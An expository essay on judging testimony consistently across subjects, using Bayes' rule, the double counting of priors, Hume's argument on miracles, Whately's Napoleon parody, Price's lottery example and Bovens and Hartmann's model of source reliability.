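# Judging Testimony by the Same Standard Across Subjects

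## What an evidential standard is, and when it may differ by subject

Testimony is a person's report that something is so, offered as a reason to believe it. It includes a neighbour's account of an accident, an expert's opinion and a published finding. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from testimony. An evidential standard is whatever a hearer requires of testimony before accepting it. People require different things on different subjects, and philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long disagreed about when that is reasonable.

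Two drivers each come home with a dented fender that has some blood and brown hair on it. Both are sober and honest, have good eyesight, and have nothing to gain from their story. One reports hitting a deer, and the other reports hitting a bigfoot, the large ape-like creature of North American folklore. Nearly everyone would believe the first driver and doubt the second. The neurologist Steven Novella used a version of this example in *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), on the NeuroLogica Blog, to argue that the difference in treatment is common sense. He was answering a reader who suspected a double standard. The reader wrote that if aliens really were making half-hidden visits to Earth, people might never realise it, because a hearer can always demand more evidence based on a gut feeling. The hearer could even lower the starting estimate of the claim's probability afterwards, until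 it was just low enough to dismiss the evidence.

The reader is complaining of inconsistency. If the two drivers are equally good witnesses, a hearer who believes only one of them seems to be judging the testimony by its conclusion. Novella and his reader are both partly right, and it takes a little probability theory to see where each is right.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A hearer starts with a prior probability, which is how likely the claim seems before the testimony. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the testimony. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. If a witness would give a certain report in 80 of 100 cases where it was true and in 4 of 100 cases where it was false, the ratio is 20. Combining the prior probability with the likelihood ratio gives the posterior probability, which is how likely the claim is after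 the testimony. The standard of proof is the posterior probability that the hearer requires before accepting the claim or acting on it.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs the combination, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds of *a* to *b* convert back into a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

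An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates the calculation. Blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and an expert testifies that 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. The true source would almost certainly match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If the prior probability that the defendant left the blood is 1%, the posterior odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, whereas a juror who ignored the prior might well have said 95%.

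Strong evidence can therefore leave a claim improbable. The online guide *Bayes' rule*, from Arbital, gives a medical example in which about 1 blood donor in 100,000 had HIV, and a positive screening test was about 500 times as likely for an infected donor as for an uninfected one. The odds were still about 200 to 1 that a donor who tested positive was uninfected, even though the test was a good one. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by about 500, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, whatever the odds were beforehand. A hearer can thus treat evidence as equally strong across subjects and still reach very different conclusions, because the prior odds differ.

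In the case of the two drivers, suppose each driver's word, together with the dent and the hair, has a likelihood ratio of 20. A hearer who started with even odds on a deer strike and a one-in-a-million chance of bigfoot now puts the deer strike at about 95% and bigfoot at about one in 50,000. The hearer has given both drivers' testimony the same weight, so the charge of inconsistency fails.

### Four things people call a higher standard

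Someone who says that bigfoot reports ought to meet a higher standard may mean only that they have a lower prior probability, as in the sum above. This is defensible if the hearer bases the prior on what people already know about the world, sets it above zero, and does not adjust it to suit the testimony. In Novella's version, the evidence needed to overturn a conclusion is proportional to the evidence that established it. He compares a company claiming a free-energy device, which would overturn the laws of thermodynamics, with one claiming a slightly better lithium battery, and few people would ask both companies for the same evidence.

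The reader's worry about gut feelings remains, because priors are hard to fix exactly, but often an exact prior isn't needed. In *State v. Boyd*, a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, an expert's figures implied that one unrelated man in 1,121 would match the child's genes by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's calculation for the whole range of priors shows that the posterior probability of paternity passes 90% once the prior exceeds about 0.8%. People who disagreed widely about the prior would still have had to agree about the verdict. Where the conclusion does depend on the prior, the hearer at least knows what the disagreement is about.

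A higher standard of proof is different, because it concerns what to do with a probability once the hearer has one. Courts demand more for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages, and one explanation is the relative harm of the possible mistakes. Suppose convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then makes sense only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Legal scholars dispute whether the threshold should also rise with the gravity of the charge. For testimony in general, a hearer may raise the threshold if they can say which errors do more harm and don't confuse declining to act on a claim with finding it false. A juror who acquits at 80% still thinks the defendant is probably guilty. The threshold can also be lower when ignoring a true report would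 do more harm than acting on a false one. A report that a well is poisoned justifies testing the water even when no one yet thinks the report is likely to be true.

Differential scrutiny means searching harder for flaws in the evidence for an unwelcome or unexpected claim than in equal evidence for a welcome or expected one. Experiments suggest that people do this routinely. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that their subjects spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and judged them weaker. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends much of this practice, although it looks like what the reader complained of. He imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates, hearing an argument that the soul is immortal, which Cebes does not believe. In one version, Cebes reasons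 that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and stops there. In another, he suspects a mistake, looks harder, and finds a real equivocation. In both versions he would have been persuaded if he had not already disbelieved the conclusion, but in the second he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who hoped that the soul was immortal.

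Kelly treats how long to spend checking something as a practical question, like whether one has a plane to catch. Scientists spend more effort on anomalies than on results that their theories already explain, and he sees nothing unreasonable in that. But a person who checks only unwelcome evidence will find flaws on one side and miss those on the other, and Kelly thinks anyone who becomes aware of this should be less confident of the beliefs that have benefited. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, is stricter. It argues that hard scrutiny is a virtue only in someone capable of evaluating the counterevidence generously, and that without this capacity it is irrational for the same reasons as dogmatism. This requirement seems right, but it is difficult to apply from outside, because a hearer who could never have accepted the evidence may raise the same objections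 as one who could.

The remaining option is to lower the likelihood ratio itself, and there can be good grounds for doing so. Perhaps drivers mistake bears for bigfoot more often than they mistake anything for a deer, or perhaps hoaxers prefer bigfoot. Either fact would raise the chance of a false report and so lower the ratio. But the hearer needs evidence for such facts apart from the improbability of the claim. A hearer who lowers the ratio merely because the claim was improbable to begin with counts that improbability twice, once in the prior and again in judging the witness. Whether the content of a report can by itself reveal something about the witness's reliability is a harder question, and the formal models that address it still count the prior only once.

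Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, the psychologists who ran the best-known experiment on the subject, defended some discounting of this kind. They thought there could be "no real quarrel" with treating studies that fit one's expectations as better studies, so long as the expectations were well founded. Kelly rejects this because it makes a hearer's conclusion depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Suppose a hearer has no opinion and consults two equally reliable authorities, one of whom affirms a claim and one of whom denies it. Each carries a ratio of 20 in their own direction, so an even-handed hearer returns to even odds. But suppose the hearer cuts the ratio to 2 for whichever authority contradicts the opinion just formed. If the affirming authority speaks first, the odds go to 20 to 1 in favour and then back only to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the denying authority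 speaks first, the hearer ends at 9%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so an arbitrary choice of whom to consult first decides the conclusion. A hearer could escape the objection by going back and discounting the earlier authority too, because of what the later one said. But that concedes Kelly's point, since the opinion formed first would no longer get special treatment.

### Three witnesses

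Double counting causes a modest error when there is one witness and a large one when there are several. Suppose a claim's prior odds are 1 to 99, and each supporting witness has a likelihood ratio of 20. One witness raises the odds to 20 to 99, or 17%, the same as in the blood example. If the witnesses are independent, each additional one multiplies the odds by 20. A hearer who double counts starts from the same prior but thinks the story so unlikely that anyone who tells it must be a poor witness, and so cuts each witness's ratio to 2.

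| Independent witnesses | Posterior probability, ratio of 20 | Posterior probability, ratio cut to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% |

After one witness the two hearers would probably behave alike, since neither believes the claim. After three, the hearer who double counts is nearly certain that the claim is false, while the other is nearly certain that it is true. The double-counting hearer's odds are too low by a factor of 10 after one witness, 100 after two and 1,000 after three, and the factor grows with each further witness. The usual remedy for an improbable story is corroboration, meaning evidence from a source independent of the witness. Double counting weakens this remedy too, because the hearer applies the same discount to every new source.

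The calculation depends heavily on the witnesses being independent. If all three heard the story from one person, they count as one witness, and the answer stays at 17%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a British case in which the court overlooked this kind of dependence. Sally Clark lost two infant sons, and a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He got that figure by squaring the chance of one, which assumes that no genetic or environmental factor could link the brothers' deaths. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. So a hearer who doubts three improbable reports because the witnesses may have talked to one another has a legitimate objection, which further inquiry can settle.

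*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, by the economists Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), presents a formal model of a closely related error. People in the model receive signals, some of them ambiguous. They interpret each signal in the light of what they currently believe, then revise the belief as though they had observed the interpretation itself. The economists call this "double updating". It can drive two people apart even when both see exactly the same signals, because each counts the ambiguous ones as support for their own view. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, found an error of this kind in people who had to work out which of two causes had produced an effect. In the three-witness example, the discount was fixed, so the stubborn hearer's confidence still rose slowly. Double updating can be worse, because a hearer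 who reads each vague report as favouring the existing opinion can move in the wrong direction.

In *good if make prior after data instead of before*, the blogger dynomight uses "double-counting" for the reverse of this mistake, which is changing the prior because of the evidence and then applying the same evidence again. Novella's reader feared a version of this, in which the hearer lowers the prior after the fact until it is low enough to dismiss the testimony. dynomight accepts the textbook objection to changing the prior after seeing the evidence but thinks real problems sometimes call for it anyway. Whether or not that is right, a hearer who revises the prior after hearing a witness ought to be ready to raise it as well as lower it.

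### Why a standard that depends on the prior undermines testimony

The figures show that double counting leads to error. There is also a broader argument, that it defeats the purpose of listening to witnesses at all:

1. A hearer whose standard depends on the prior assigns a smaller likelihood ratio to a report the less the hearer expected it.
2. Witnesses therefore have the least power to correct such a hearer on the subjects where the hearer is most confidently wrong.
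3. The hearer in effect judges the reliability of witnesses by whether they agree, so that a mistaken opinion makes its critics look unreliable and its supporters look sound.
4. People who expect disbelief stop reporting what they have seen, and the hearer takes the shortage of reports as further evidence against the claim.
5. Much of the value of testimony lies in telling people things they did not already think.
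6. So a standard of this kind destroys much of the value of testimony, and does so where the hearer needs it most.

The argument depends on the words "likelihood ratio" in premise 1. If the premise were only that improbable claims end up with lower posterior probabilities, the argument would wrongly condemn every use of a prior. A hearer who gives a claim one chance in a million, but keeps each witness's likelihood ratio at 20, will put it at about 76% after five independent witnesses. A low prior delays belief, but enough good evidence overcomes it, which answers the worry about the undetectable aliens. Novella similarly replied that "high quality evidence trumps everything else", which is true only if hearers don't count the prior twice.

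Premise 2 is a matter of degree. In the three-witness example, the hearer who cuts the ratio to 2 can still be corrected, but needs seven witnesses to pass 50% when two should have been enough. No number of witnesses can correct a hearer who cuts the ratio to 1 or starts from a prior of zero. Premise 3 needs some care, because an astonishing report may be a fair reason to wonder about the person who makes it. The harm comes when the hearer relies on agreement and ignores other signs of reliability, such as the witness's past accuracy or how well they could see.

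Premise 4, unlike the others, is about the effect on other people, and it is an empirical claim that may hold for some subjects and fail for others. It also supports a different kind of complaint. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* defends the idea that habits of belief can be bad for a community without being irrational in the individuals who have them. A hearer who discourages witnesses may harm the community while reasoning correctly from the reports that do arrive. The reasoning goes wrong only at the last step, when the hearer counts silence as evidence. If people would keep quiet whether or not they had seen the thing, their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides little or no evidence.

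### Isolated demands for rigor

The everyday form of the charge, that someone is making an "isolated demand for rigor", takes its name from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), published on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagines Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought and belongs to nobody. Yet when he puts the proceeds in a bank, he expects the banker to recognise him the next day. Alexander does not object to the philosophy itself, which would abolish all property, including the rustler's, if applied to everyone. He objects that Heraclitus applies it only when he wants other people's cows.

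Alexander's scientific example is closer to the problem of testimony. A "Science Czar" reads a study which finds that minimum wages help the economy, and asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. When the economists provide one, he objects that the study only shows a correlation and asks for a randomised trial. When they produce that, he worries about unpublished negative results. Each of these objections is sound, but when someone reports a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction, from six restaurants in Ohio, the Czar declares the debate over.

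A low prior does not excuse his inconsistency in grading the studies. If he was already confident that minimum wages do harm, he could reasonably want a lot of evidence before changing his mind. But then the six restaurants should have added almost nothing to his confidence, and he should not present them as what settled the question. In *Selective scepticism*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a similar warning sign, that the more strongly a person already believes a claim, the weaker the evidence they accept as "good". One of his examples is a person who accepts nothing short of a randomised trial until someone challenges their own view, and then answers with an anecdote.

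People often take the accusation of an isolated demand for rigor too far. Showing that a demand is isolated does not show that it is mistaken. A pseudonymous neuroscience blogger at Discover gives the example of a creationist who criticises only evolutionary biology but may still find a real error in a particular paper. The critic is right about that paper, but the overall picture is skewed, because someone who examines only one side becomes in effect a partisan for the other, even unintentionally. Wanting more evidence from the driver who reports a bigfoot than from the one who reports a deer is not an isolated demand if the reason is that a bigfoot has a lower prior probability. The demand is isolated if the hearer rejects the bigfoot report because the road was dark and the driver was tired, without asking how dark the road was or how tired the driver was in the deer case.

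## Hume on miracles and Whately's case against Napoleon

In the best-known dispute about testimony, each side accused the other of using two standards. John Locke had argued in 1690 that people should give less credit to strange reports, but he made an exception for miracles because a God who wanted people's attention might well do something strange. The Scottish philosopher David Hume removed the exception in "Of Miracles," a section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He asked readers to judge reports of miracles by experience, as they would any other report. In 1819 Richard Whately, a clergyman and logician, replied that Hume's admirers judged nothing else this way, and that if they did, they would have to doubt that Napoleon existed.

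### Hume's maxim and his complaints about witnesses

The first part of Hume's essay is a general argument:

1. People trust witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. There is no necessary connection between the two.
2. Experience also teaches when reports go wrong, for instance when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, or have an interest in what they say.
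3. If the reported fact is unusual, experience of the world counts against it, and this weakens the testimony in proportion.
4. The laws of nature have uniform experience behind them, which Hume calls a "proof", the strongest support that experience can give.
5. A miracle violates a law of nature, so there is a proof against every miracle.
6. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event.

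The last step is Hume's maxim. If someone tells him that a dead man was restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the person is lying or mistaken, or that it happened, and he will "always reject the greater miracle". Langtry points out in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous* that Hume settles how to treat extraordinary reports in general before turning to miracles. The first three steps apply to the driver's report of hitting a bigfoot as much as to a report of a resurrection.

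In the second part, Hume withdraws his concession that the witnesses might be as good as witnesses can be. He says that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses with the good sense, education and honesty to rule out delusion and fraud. He adds that people enjoy surprise and wonder, that believers will lie for a holy cause, and that reports of miracles are most common among "ignorant and barbarous nations". Rival religions also claim rival miracles, and their witnesses count against each other, as historians from Caesar's party and Pompey's would if each side claimed to have won the same battle.

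These complaints concern the likelihood ratio, and they would be good grounds for lowering it if Hume could show that false reports of miracles are common without assuming that all such reports are false. Some of his evidence meets this condition, because investigators had exposed many frauds, but the reports that nobody had exposed do not. Hume's most awkward example was a series of cures at the tomb of the Abbé Paris, a follower of the Jansenist movement in the Catholic Church. In one case 120 witnesses came forward, and the Jesuits badly wanted to discredit the cures but never managed to. Hume thought the "absolute impossibility or miraculous nature" of the events was enough to refute the reports.

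He also praised a physician, de Sylva, whom the head of the Paris police sent to examine one of the women. De Sylva declared that she could not have been as ill as the witnesses had shown, because nobody so ill could have recovered so completely in so short a time. That was a fair inference if he knew from other patients how long recovery takes. But Hume would be double counting if he then added these witnesses to the list of people who had told false stories about miracles and used that list to discredit the next cure.

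### Whether no testimony could suffice, or none has

Philosophers have read Hume's conclusion in two ways. Price in 1767 and C. D. Broad in 1916 took him to mean that no testimony could ever be enough to establish a miracle. On this reading, our experience of nature always outweighs our experience of human honesty, because only the first is uniform. On the other reading, Hume claims only that no testimony has been enough so far. His own words support both readings. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman points out that Hume first wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability", then changed "can ever" to "has ever" in the 1768 edition.

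Hume's own examples favour the weaker reading, up to a point. He says philosophers ought to accept as certain that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600 if writers in every language agreed that it was and travellers brought home the same tradition from everywhere. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died, lain buried for a month and come back to reign for three more years, even if every historian of England reported it. Human "knavery and folly" are so common that he would sooner suspect an astonishing conspiracy. If such a story were offered in support of a new religion, he thinks sensible people should reject it "without farther examination".

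It seems, then, that Hume thought testimony could in principle establish an event contrary to the usual course of nature, doubted that it ever had, and denied that it could do so when the event was to be the foundation of a religion. Parsons stresses this last restriction in *Hume on Miracles*, and it makes Hume's thesis much narrower than a ban on believing in marvels.

Someone who thinks that no testimony for a miracle has yet been enough must still examine the next report, because it could be the first that is. Someone who thinks that no testimony could ever be enough can ignore the report, but to justify that view in terms of probability, they need either a prior of zero or a reason why no witnesses, however good and however many, could raise the likelihood ratio far enough.

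### Whately's doubts about Napoleon

In *Historic Doubts Relative To Napoleon Buonaparte* (1819), Whately writes as an earnest disciple of Hume, whom he quotes in the footnotes. Napoleon was then alive and a British prisoner on St Helena. An ordinary English reader knew this mostly from newspapers, so Whately asks whether the papers have the means of knowing it, whether they stand to gain from the story, and whether they agree with one another.

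In Whately's case against Napoleon, newspaper editors rely on unnamed foreign correspondents who may not exist. Editors sell more copies when the news is astonishing, and a government that wants taxes benefits from a frightening foreign enemy. Some writers say Napoleon led the charge over the bridge of Lodi, while others say he stayed safely in the rear. People who say they were at Waterloo differ by three or four hours about when the battle began, even though it began with cannon fire. The sightseers who rowed out at Plymouth to look at the prisoner saw a man in a cocked hat and were told he was Napoleon.

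Whately also argues, in his mock case against Napoleon's existence, that the story itself is implausible. An obscure Corsican subdues most of Europe and loses one great army after another, yet the French are ready each time to give him a new one. He beats every nation except the English, as he would in a story invented to please the English.

Suppose a sceptic rejects miracles because the witnesses had an interest, contradicted one another, got the story at many removes and told of things unlike ordinary experience. If Whately's parody works, the same sceptic must also reject Napoleon's existence. But Napoleon existed, and people in 1819 were reasonable to think so, so these grounds are not enough for rejecting a report. The sceptic must give a further argument or admit to judging religion more severely than other subjects. It doesn't follow that any miracle occurred, or that the evidence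 for one is as good as the evidence for Napoleon. In his preface, Whately calls a person unfair if he is swayed in one case by objections that he would laugh at in another. He says that someone who rejected such evidence on every subject, and disbelieved in the pyramids too, would be silly or insane but not unfair.

Napoleon's career and a dead man's return to life are improbable in different ways. Generals had seized power before Napoleon, and hard winters had ruined armies. His career is improbable only as a whole sequence of events, and so is almost anyone's life before one hears of it. A dead man's return has no known precedent. Whately answers that there are laws of human conduct as well as of matter, as Hume himself held, and that the French broke them by following a man who had already lost four armies until he lost a fifth. But he allows that laws of conduct have more exceptions than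 laws of matter. In a late postscript he concedes that Napoleon's history contains nothing miraculous in the ordinary sense, but still maintains that it is at least as improbable as anything in scripture. Anyone who thinks that breaches of physical law are the least probable events of all will accept this concession and therefore reject his comparison with scripture.

The likely errors also differ between the two cases. London editors and the French and Russian governments had different reasons to exaggerate, but they all described the same man. After the battle of Borodino, the French and the Russians each published an official account claiming victory, yet they agreed about who was commanding the French. Enemies would have had to cooperate for twenty years to invent Napoleon. A shared faith, however, may lead all the witnesses to a miracle into the same mistake. The comparison favours Whately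 on one point. He notes that the newspapers made money from their stories, whereas the first Christians are said to have risked death for theirs. That is good evidence that they were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they weren't mistaken.

Whately's parody does succeed against Hume's advice to reject reports of religious miracles without examining them. A doubter who stopped at the newspapers' faults would never reach the treaties, debts and graves, which are much better evidence for Napoleon than anything Whately lets his reader consider. Whately remarks in the preface that people are often right to be convinced but mistaken about what convinced them. So someone who refutes a believer's stated reasons may not have addressed the best evidence.

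### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a nonconformist minister, had attacked the maxim half a century earlier. He had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes's death, and *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) argues that he took up the work to refute Hume on miracles. In a dissertation of 1767, which Earman reprints, Price observed that weak testimony overcomes huge improbabilities every day. A lottery result is far less likely beforehand than a mistake in the newspaper, but people still believe the newspaper. If Hume's maxim required comparing those two improbabilities, it would rule out believing the results of any large lottery.

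An example with modern numbers shows why the newspaper deserves belief. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, and a paper that prints the right number 99% of the time reports that ticket 4,318,207 has won. The prior probability that this ticket would win was one in ten million. If the paper's errors are spread evenly over the losing numbers, the chance that it would print this number by mistake is one in a hundred divided by about ten million, or about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 divided by one billionth, or about 990 million. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 99 to 1, so the report is 99% likely to be true, the same as the paper's overall accuracy.

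The result depends entirely on false reports being spread evenly across the numbers. They could instead favour one number, because it is 7,777,777 or belongs to the editor's brother-in-law, while the paper's overall accuracy remained 99%.

| Share of the paper's errors that fall on the reported number | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (even spread) | 990 million | 99% |
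| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 million | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 198 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Even slight clustering of errors on the striking number is enough to discredit the report. If more than about one error in 100,000 falls on that number, the report is more likely to be false than true. A hearer who disbelieves it is not counting the prior twice, because the lower likelihood ratio comes from how the errors are distributed.

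The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published calculations of this kind in 1814. His witness tells the truth nine times in ten and reports which of 1,000 numbers was drawn from an urn. If the witness, when lying, is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers, the report is 90% likely to be true. If the witness has a stake in number 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, a report of 79 is only 7.5% likely to be true. Laplace then replaces the numbers with 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who lies about a black ball must now say "white", so a report of white has less than a 1% chance of being true.

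Price saw part of this. He admitted that he would believe a report that number 1,500 came first out of a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, which is equally likely, because number 1 is the sort of thing people make up. He would also doubt a man who claimed to have heard his own age, the day of the month and the year drawn together. But Price thought that only the wish to deceive, not honest mistakes, could have this effect. One of his own examples shows otherwise. A witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that someone has drawn the only black ball from a heap of 100. Price put the odds at nine to one that the report is true. But in 1,000 such draws, the black ball comes out about 10 times, and the witness correctly reports 9 of them. The other 990 draws are white, and the witness mistakes 99 of them for black. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball, about 8%, are true.

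As Earman says, whether a miracle is more like the lottery or the heap depends on the details of the case. But errors about religious wonders are unlikely to be spread evenly over millions of dull alternatives, because people who invent or imagine such things tend to choose healings, apparitions and returns from the dead. So Price's reply shows that a low prior probability alone is no reason to disbelieve a witness, but it does little to defend the particular stories Hume had in mind.

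### Babbage's witnesses

One witness may be too few, but Hume had not calculated how many reliable witnesses would be enough. Charles Babbage, better known for designing mechanical computers, tried to do so in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. He compared a resurrection to drawing a white ball from an urn after a long run of black ones. If *m* people have died and stayed dead, he put the probability that the next will return at 1 in *m* + 2. In a note reproduced by the Victorian Web, he took *m* to be a million million and calculated how many witnesses would overcome such long odds. He found that 25 are enough if each tells ten truths for every falsehood, and 13 if each tells a hundred.

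Babbage wanted the falsehood of the combined testimony to be less probable than the miracle had been before anyone testified, which is more than ordinary belief requires. Making the miracle more likely than not takes 13 witnesses of the first kind, each of whom multiplies the odds by 10, or 7 of the second. Earman shows that the witnesses need not even be right more often than wrong, as long as each is more likely to report the event when it has happened than when it hasn't, by a margin that does not shrink too fast from one witness to the next.

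All of this requires the witnesses to be independent, as Babbage acknowledged. He thought nobody had yet collected the facts needed to calculate the chance of collusion. But even a tiny chance of a common cause limits what their combined testimony can prove. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a rumour or hoax would lead all the witnesses to tell the same story whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio of their combined testimony then cannot exceed a million, however many witnesses there are. With Babbage's prior of one in a million million, the odds would still be about a million to one against the miracle. A twenty-sixth witness would add almost nothing, but evidence that the witnesses had never met or heard the same preacher could add a great deal. Hume's remark about knavery and folly in the Queen Elizabeth example is a reasonable guess that such common causes are not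 rare enough for testimony to establish a miracle.

### Earman's criticism and the defence of Hume

Earman calls Hume's essay an "abject failure", first because its account of experience would prevent scientists from ever learning that a supposed law has exceptions. If uniform experience amounts to a proof that leaves no room for doubt, the prior probability of any exception is zero and no evidence can raise it. Hume himself says that an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost "reasoned justly", but that very strong testimony should have persuaded him. Earman objects that on Hume's rule nothing should have persuaded the prince, since in his experience water had always been liquid. Hume points out that the prince had never seen water in a cold climate, but every inference from experience goes from cases people have seen to cases they haven't.

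The second charge is that the maxim is empty. Earman thinks that the "falsehood" of the testimony must mean its falsehood given that the witness has spoken. On that reading, testimony meets Hume's test whenever the event is more likely than not, given the testimony. George Campbell, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, had called the maxim a most certain truth and the least significant ever ushered into the world with such solemnity. Earman objects more strongly to Hume's next claim, that even when the testimony outweighs the opposing evidence, the hearer should deduct the force of that evidence. Earman seems plainly right that this counts the opposing evidence twice, since the hearer has already weighed it in deciding which side is stronger.

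A defender of Hume can answer the charge of emptiness with another reading, proposed by the philosophers Gillies and Sobel and discussed by Earman. On this reading, the event must be more probable beforehand than a false report of it by this witness. This test is useful and gives the right answer in both kinds of lottery. With evenly spread errors, the chance that 4,318,207 would win is one in ten million and the chance of a false report of it is one in a billion, so the report passes. When half the errors fall on one number, the chance of a false report of that number is one in 200, so the report fails. Price's counterexample works only if Hume meant the newspaper's errors in general. Earman allows that Gillies and Sobel's reading is more accurate than Price's. He objects, however, that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for belief, while Hume seems to have wanted both. That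 difference matters only when the witness might well have kept quiet about the event if it had happened.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, brings out the most reasonable part of Hume's approach, which is that a hearer should judge testimony like other evidence, by what experience has shown about reports of that kind. This is a good answer to Price, who called testimony "SENSE at second-hand" and thought that a witness's manner could establish honesty without any record of past truthfulness. If manner is a guide to honesty, people know this from having compared the two. Other defenders deny that Hume meant his "probability" to obey the mathematical rules. If they are right, Earman's translations are irrelevant, but Hume also has no exact way to say how much a second or a tenth witness should count.

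Earman ends up closer to Hume than his title suggests. He would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, because he suspects that films and collective hysteria shape the stories, though a piece of the spacecraft might persuade him. He insists that this is his own opinion and that only investigating such cases could support it. Requiring investigation makes his position stronger than Hume's, since Hume offered only a few pages on the record of miracles and left out the resurrection of Jesus, the case his British contemporaries argued over most.

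### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The idea that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence was in circulation before Hume, who often gets credit for it. In the 1740s Peter Annet, a critic of the resurrection story, said that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Laplace later wrote of the "immense weight of testimonies" needed to admit a suspension of natural laws. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi used a close variant of the modern wording in the 1970s, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*.

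Annet also said that more momentous affairs need plainer evidence, but that concerns the standard of proof. The slogan is right about the prior if "extraordinary evidence" means evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Such evidence can be mundane and come from ordinary witnesses. One line of newsprint about a lottery, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 990 million.

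## Judging witnesses by the plausibility of what they say

Readers of the newspaper in the lottery example knew that it was right 99% of the time. A hearer rarely knows this much about a stranger's reliability, and may have only what the stranger says to judge it by. Suppose a walker asks a man outside a café whether there are wolves in the woods, where nobody has recorded one for a century, and he says yes. She will doubt that there are wolves, because the prior probability is low. She may also trust the man less, and so doubt his unrelated claim that the bridge ahead is closed.

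### A source that is either reliable or random

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offered a way to work out when this second doubt is justified in *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, the hearer does not know which of two kinds of source she is dealing with. A reliable source always tells the truth. An unreliable source answers at random, so its answers have no connection with the facts. The calculation needs these quantities:

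- *h* is the prior probability of the claim.
- *r* is the hearer's trust, meaning the probability that the source is reliable.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source says yes.

Before the report, *h* and *r* are independent, because the presence of wolves has no effect on what kind of witness the man is.

If the claim is true, a reliable source certainly says yes and a random one says yes with probability *a*. The overall probability of a yes is then *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*. If the claim is false, only a random source can say yes, and the probability is (1 − *r*) × *a*. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the testimony:

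likelihood ratio = [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*] / [(1 − *r*) × *a*]

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the claim:

posterior probability = *h* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*] / [*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*]

The report is also evidence about the source. A reliable source says yes only if the claim is true, which has probability *h*, while a random source says yes with probability *a*. So the odds that the source is reliable change by the ratio of the two:

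new odds of reliability = (*h* / *a*) × old odds of reliability

Trust in a witness who affirms a claim rises if the claim was more probable beforehand than a yes from someone answering at random, and falls if it was less probable. The new probability that the witness is reliable is *h* × *r* / [*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*], where *h* is the prior probability of the claim, *r* is the prior probability that the witness is reliable, and *a* is the probability that a witness answering at random says yes.

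Suppose the walker starts with trust of 0.8 and thinks an unreliable stranger would say yes half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The last column of the table shows how strongly she believes a second, unrelated claim, such as the closed bridge, after the same man affirms it, if she had put it at 50% before.

| Prior of the first claim | Likelihood ratio | First claim after the report | Trust after the report | Second claim after the same man affirms it |
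|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 99% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 0.44 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 8% | 0.07 | 54% |

The likelihood ratio is the same in every row because *h* does not appear in its formula. The man's word is as strong evidence about wolves as about anything else, and the walker has not counted the prior twice. But if he affirms a claim with a prior of 0.01, her trust in him falls from 0.80 to about 0.07. His word about the bridge then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.16, and her belief that it is closed barely changes.

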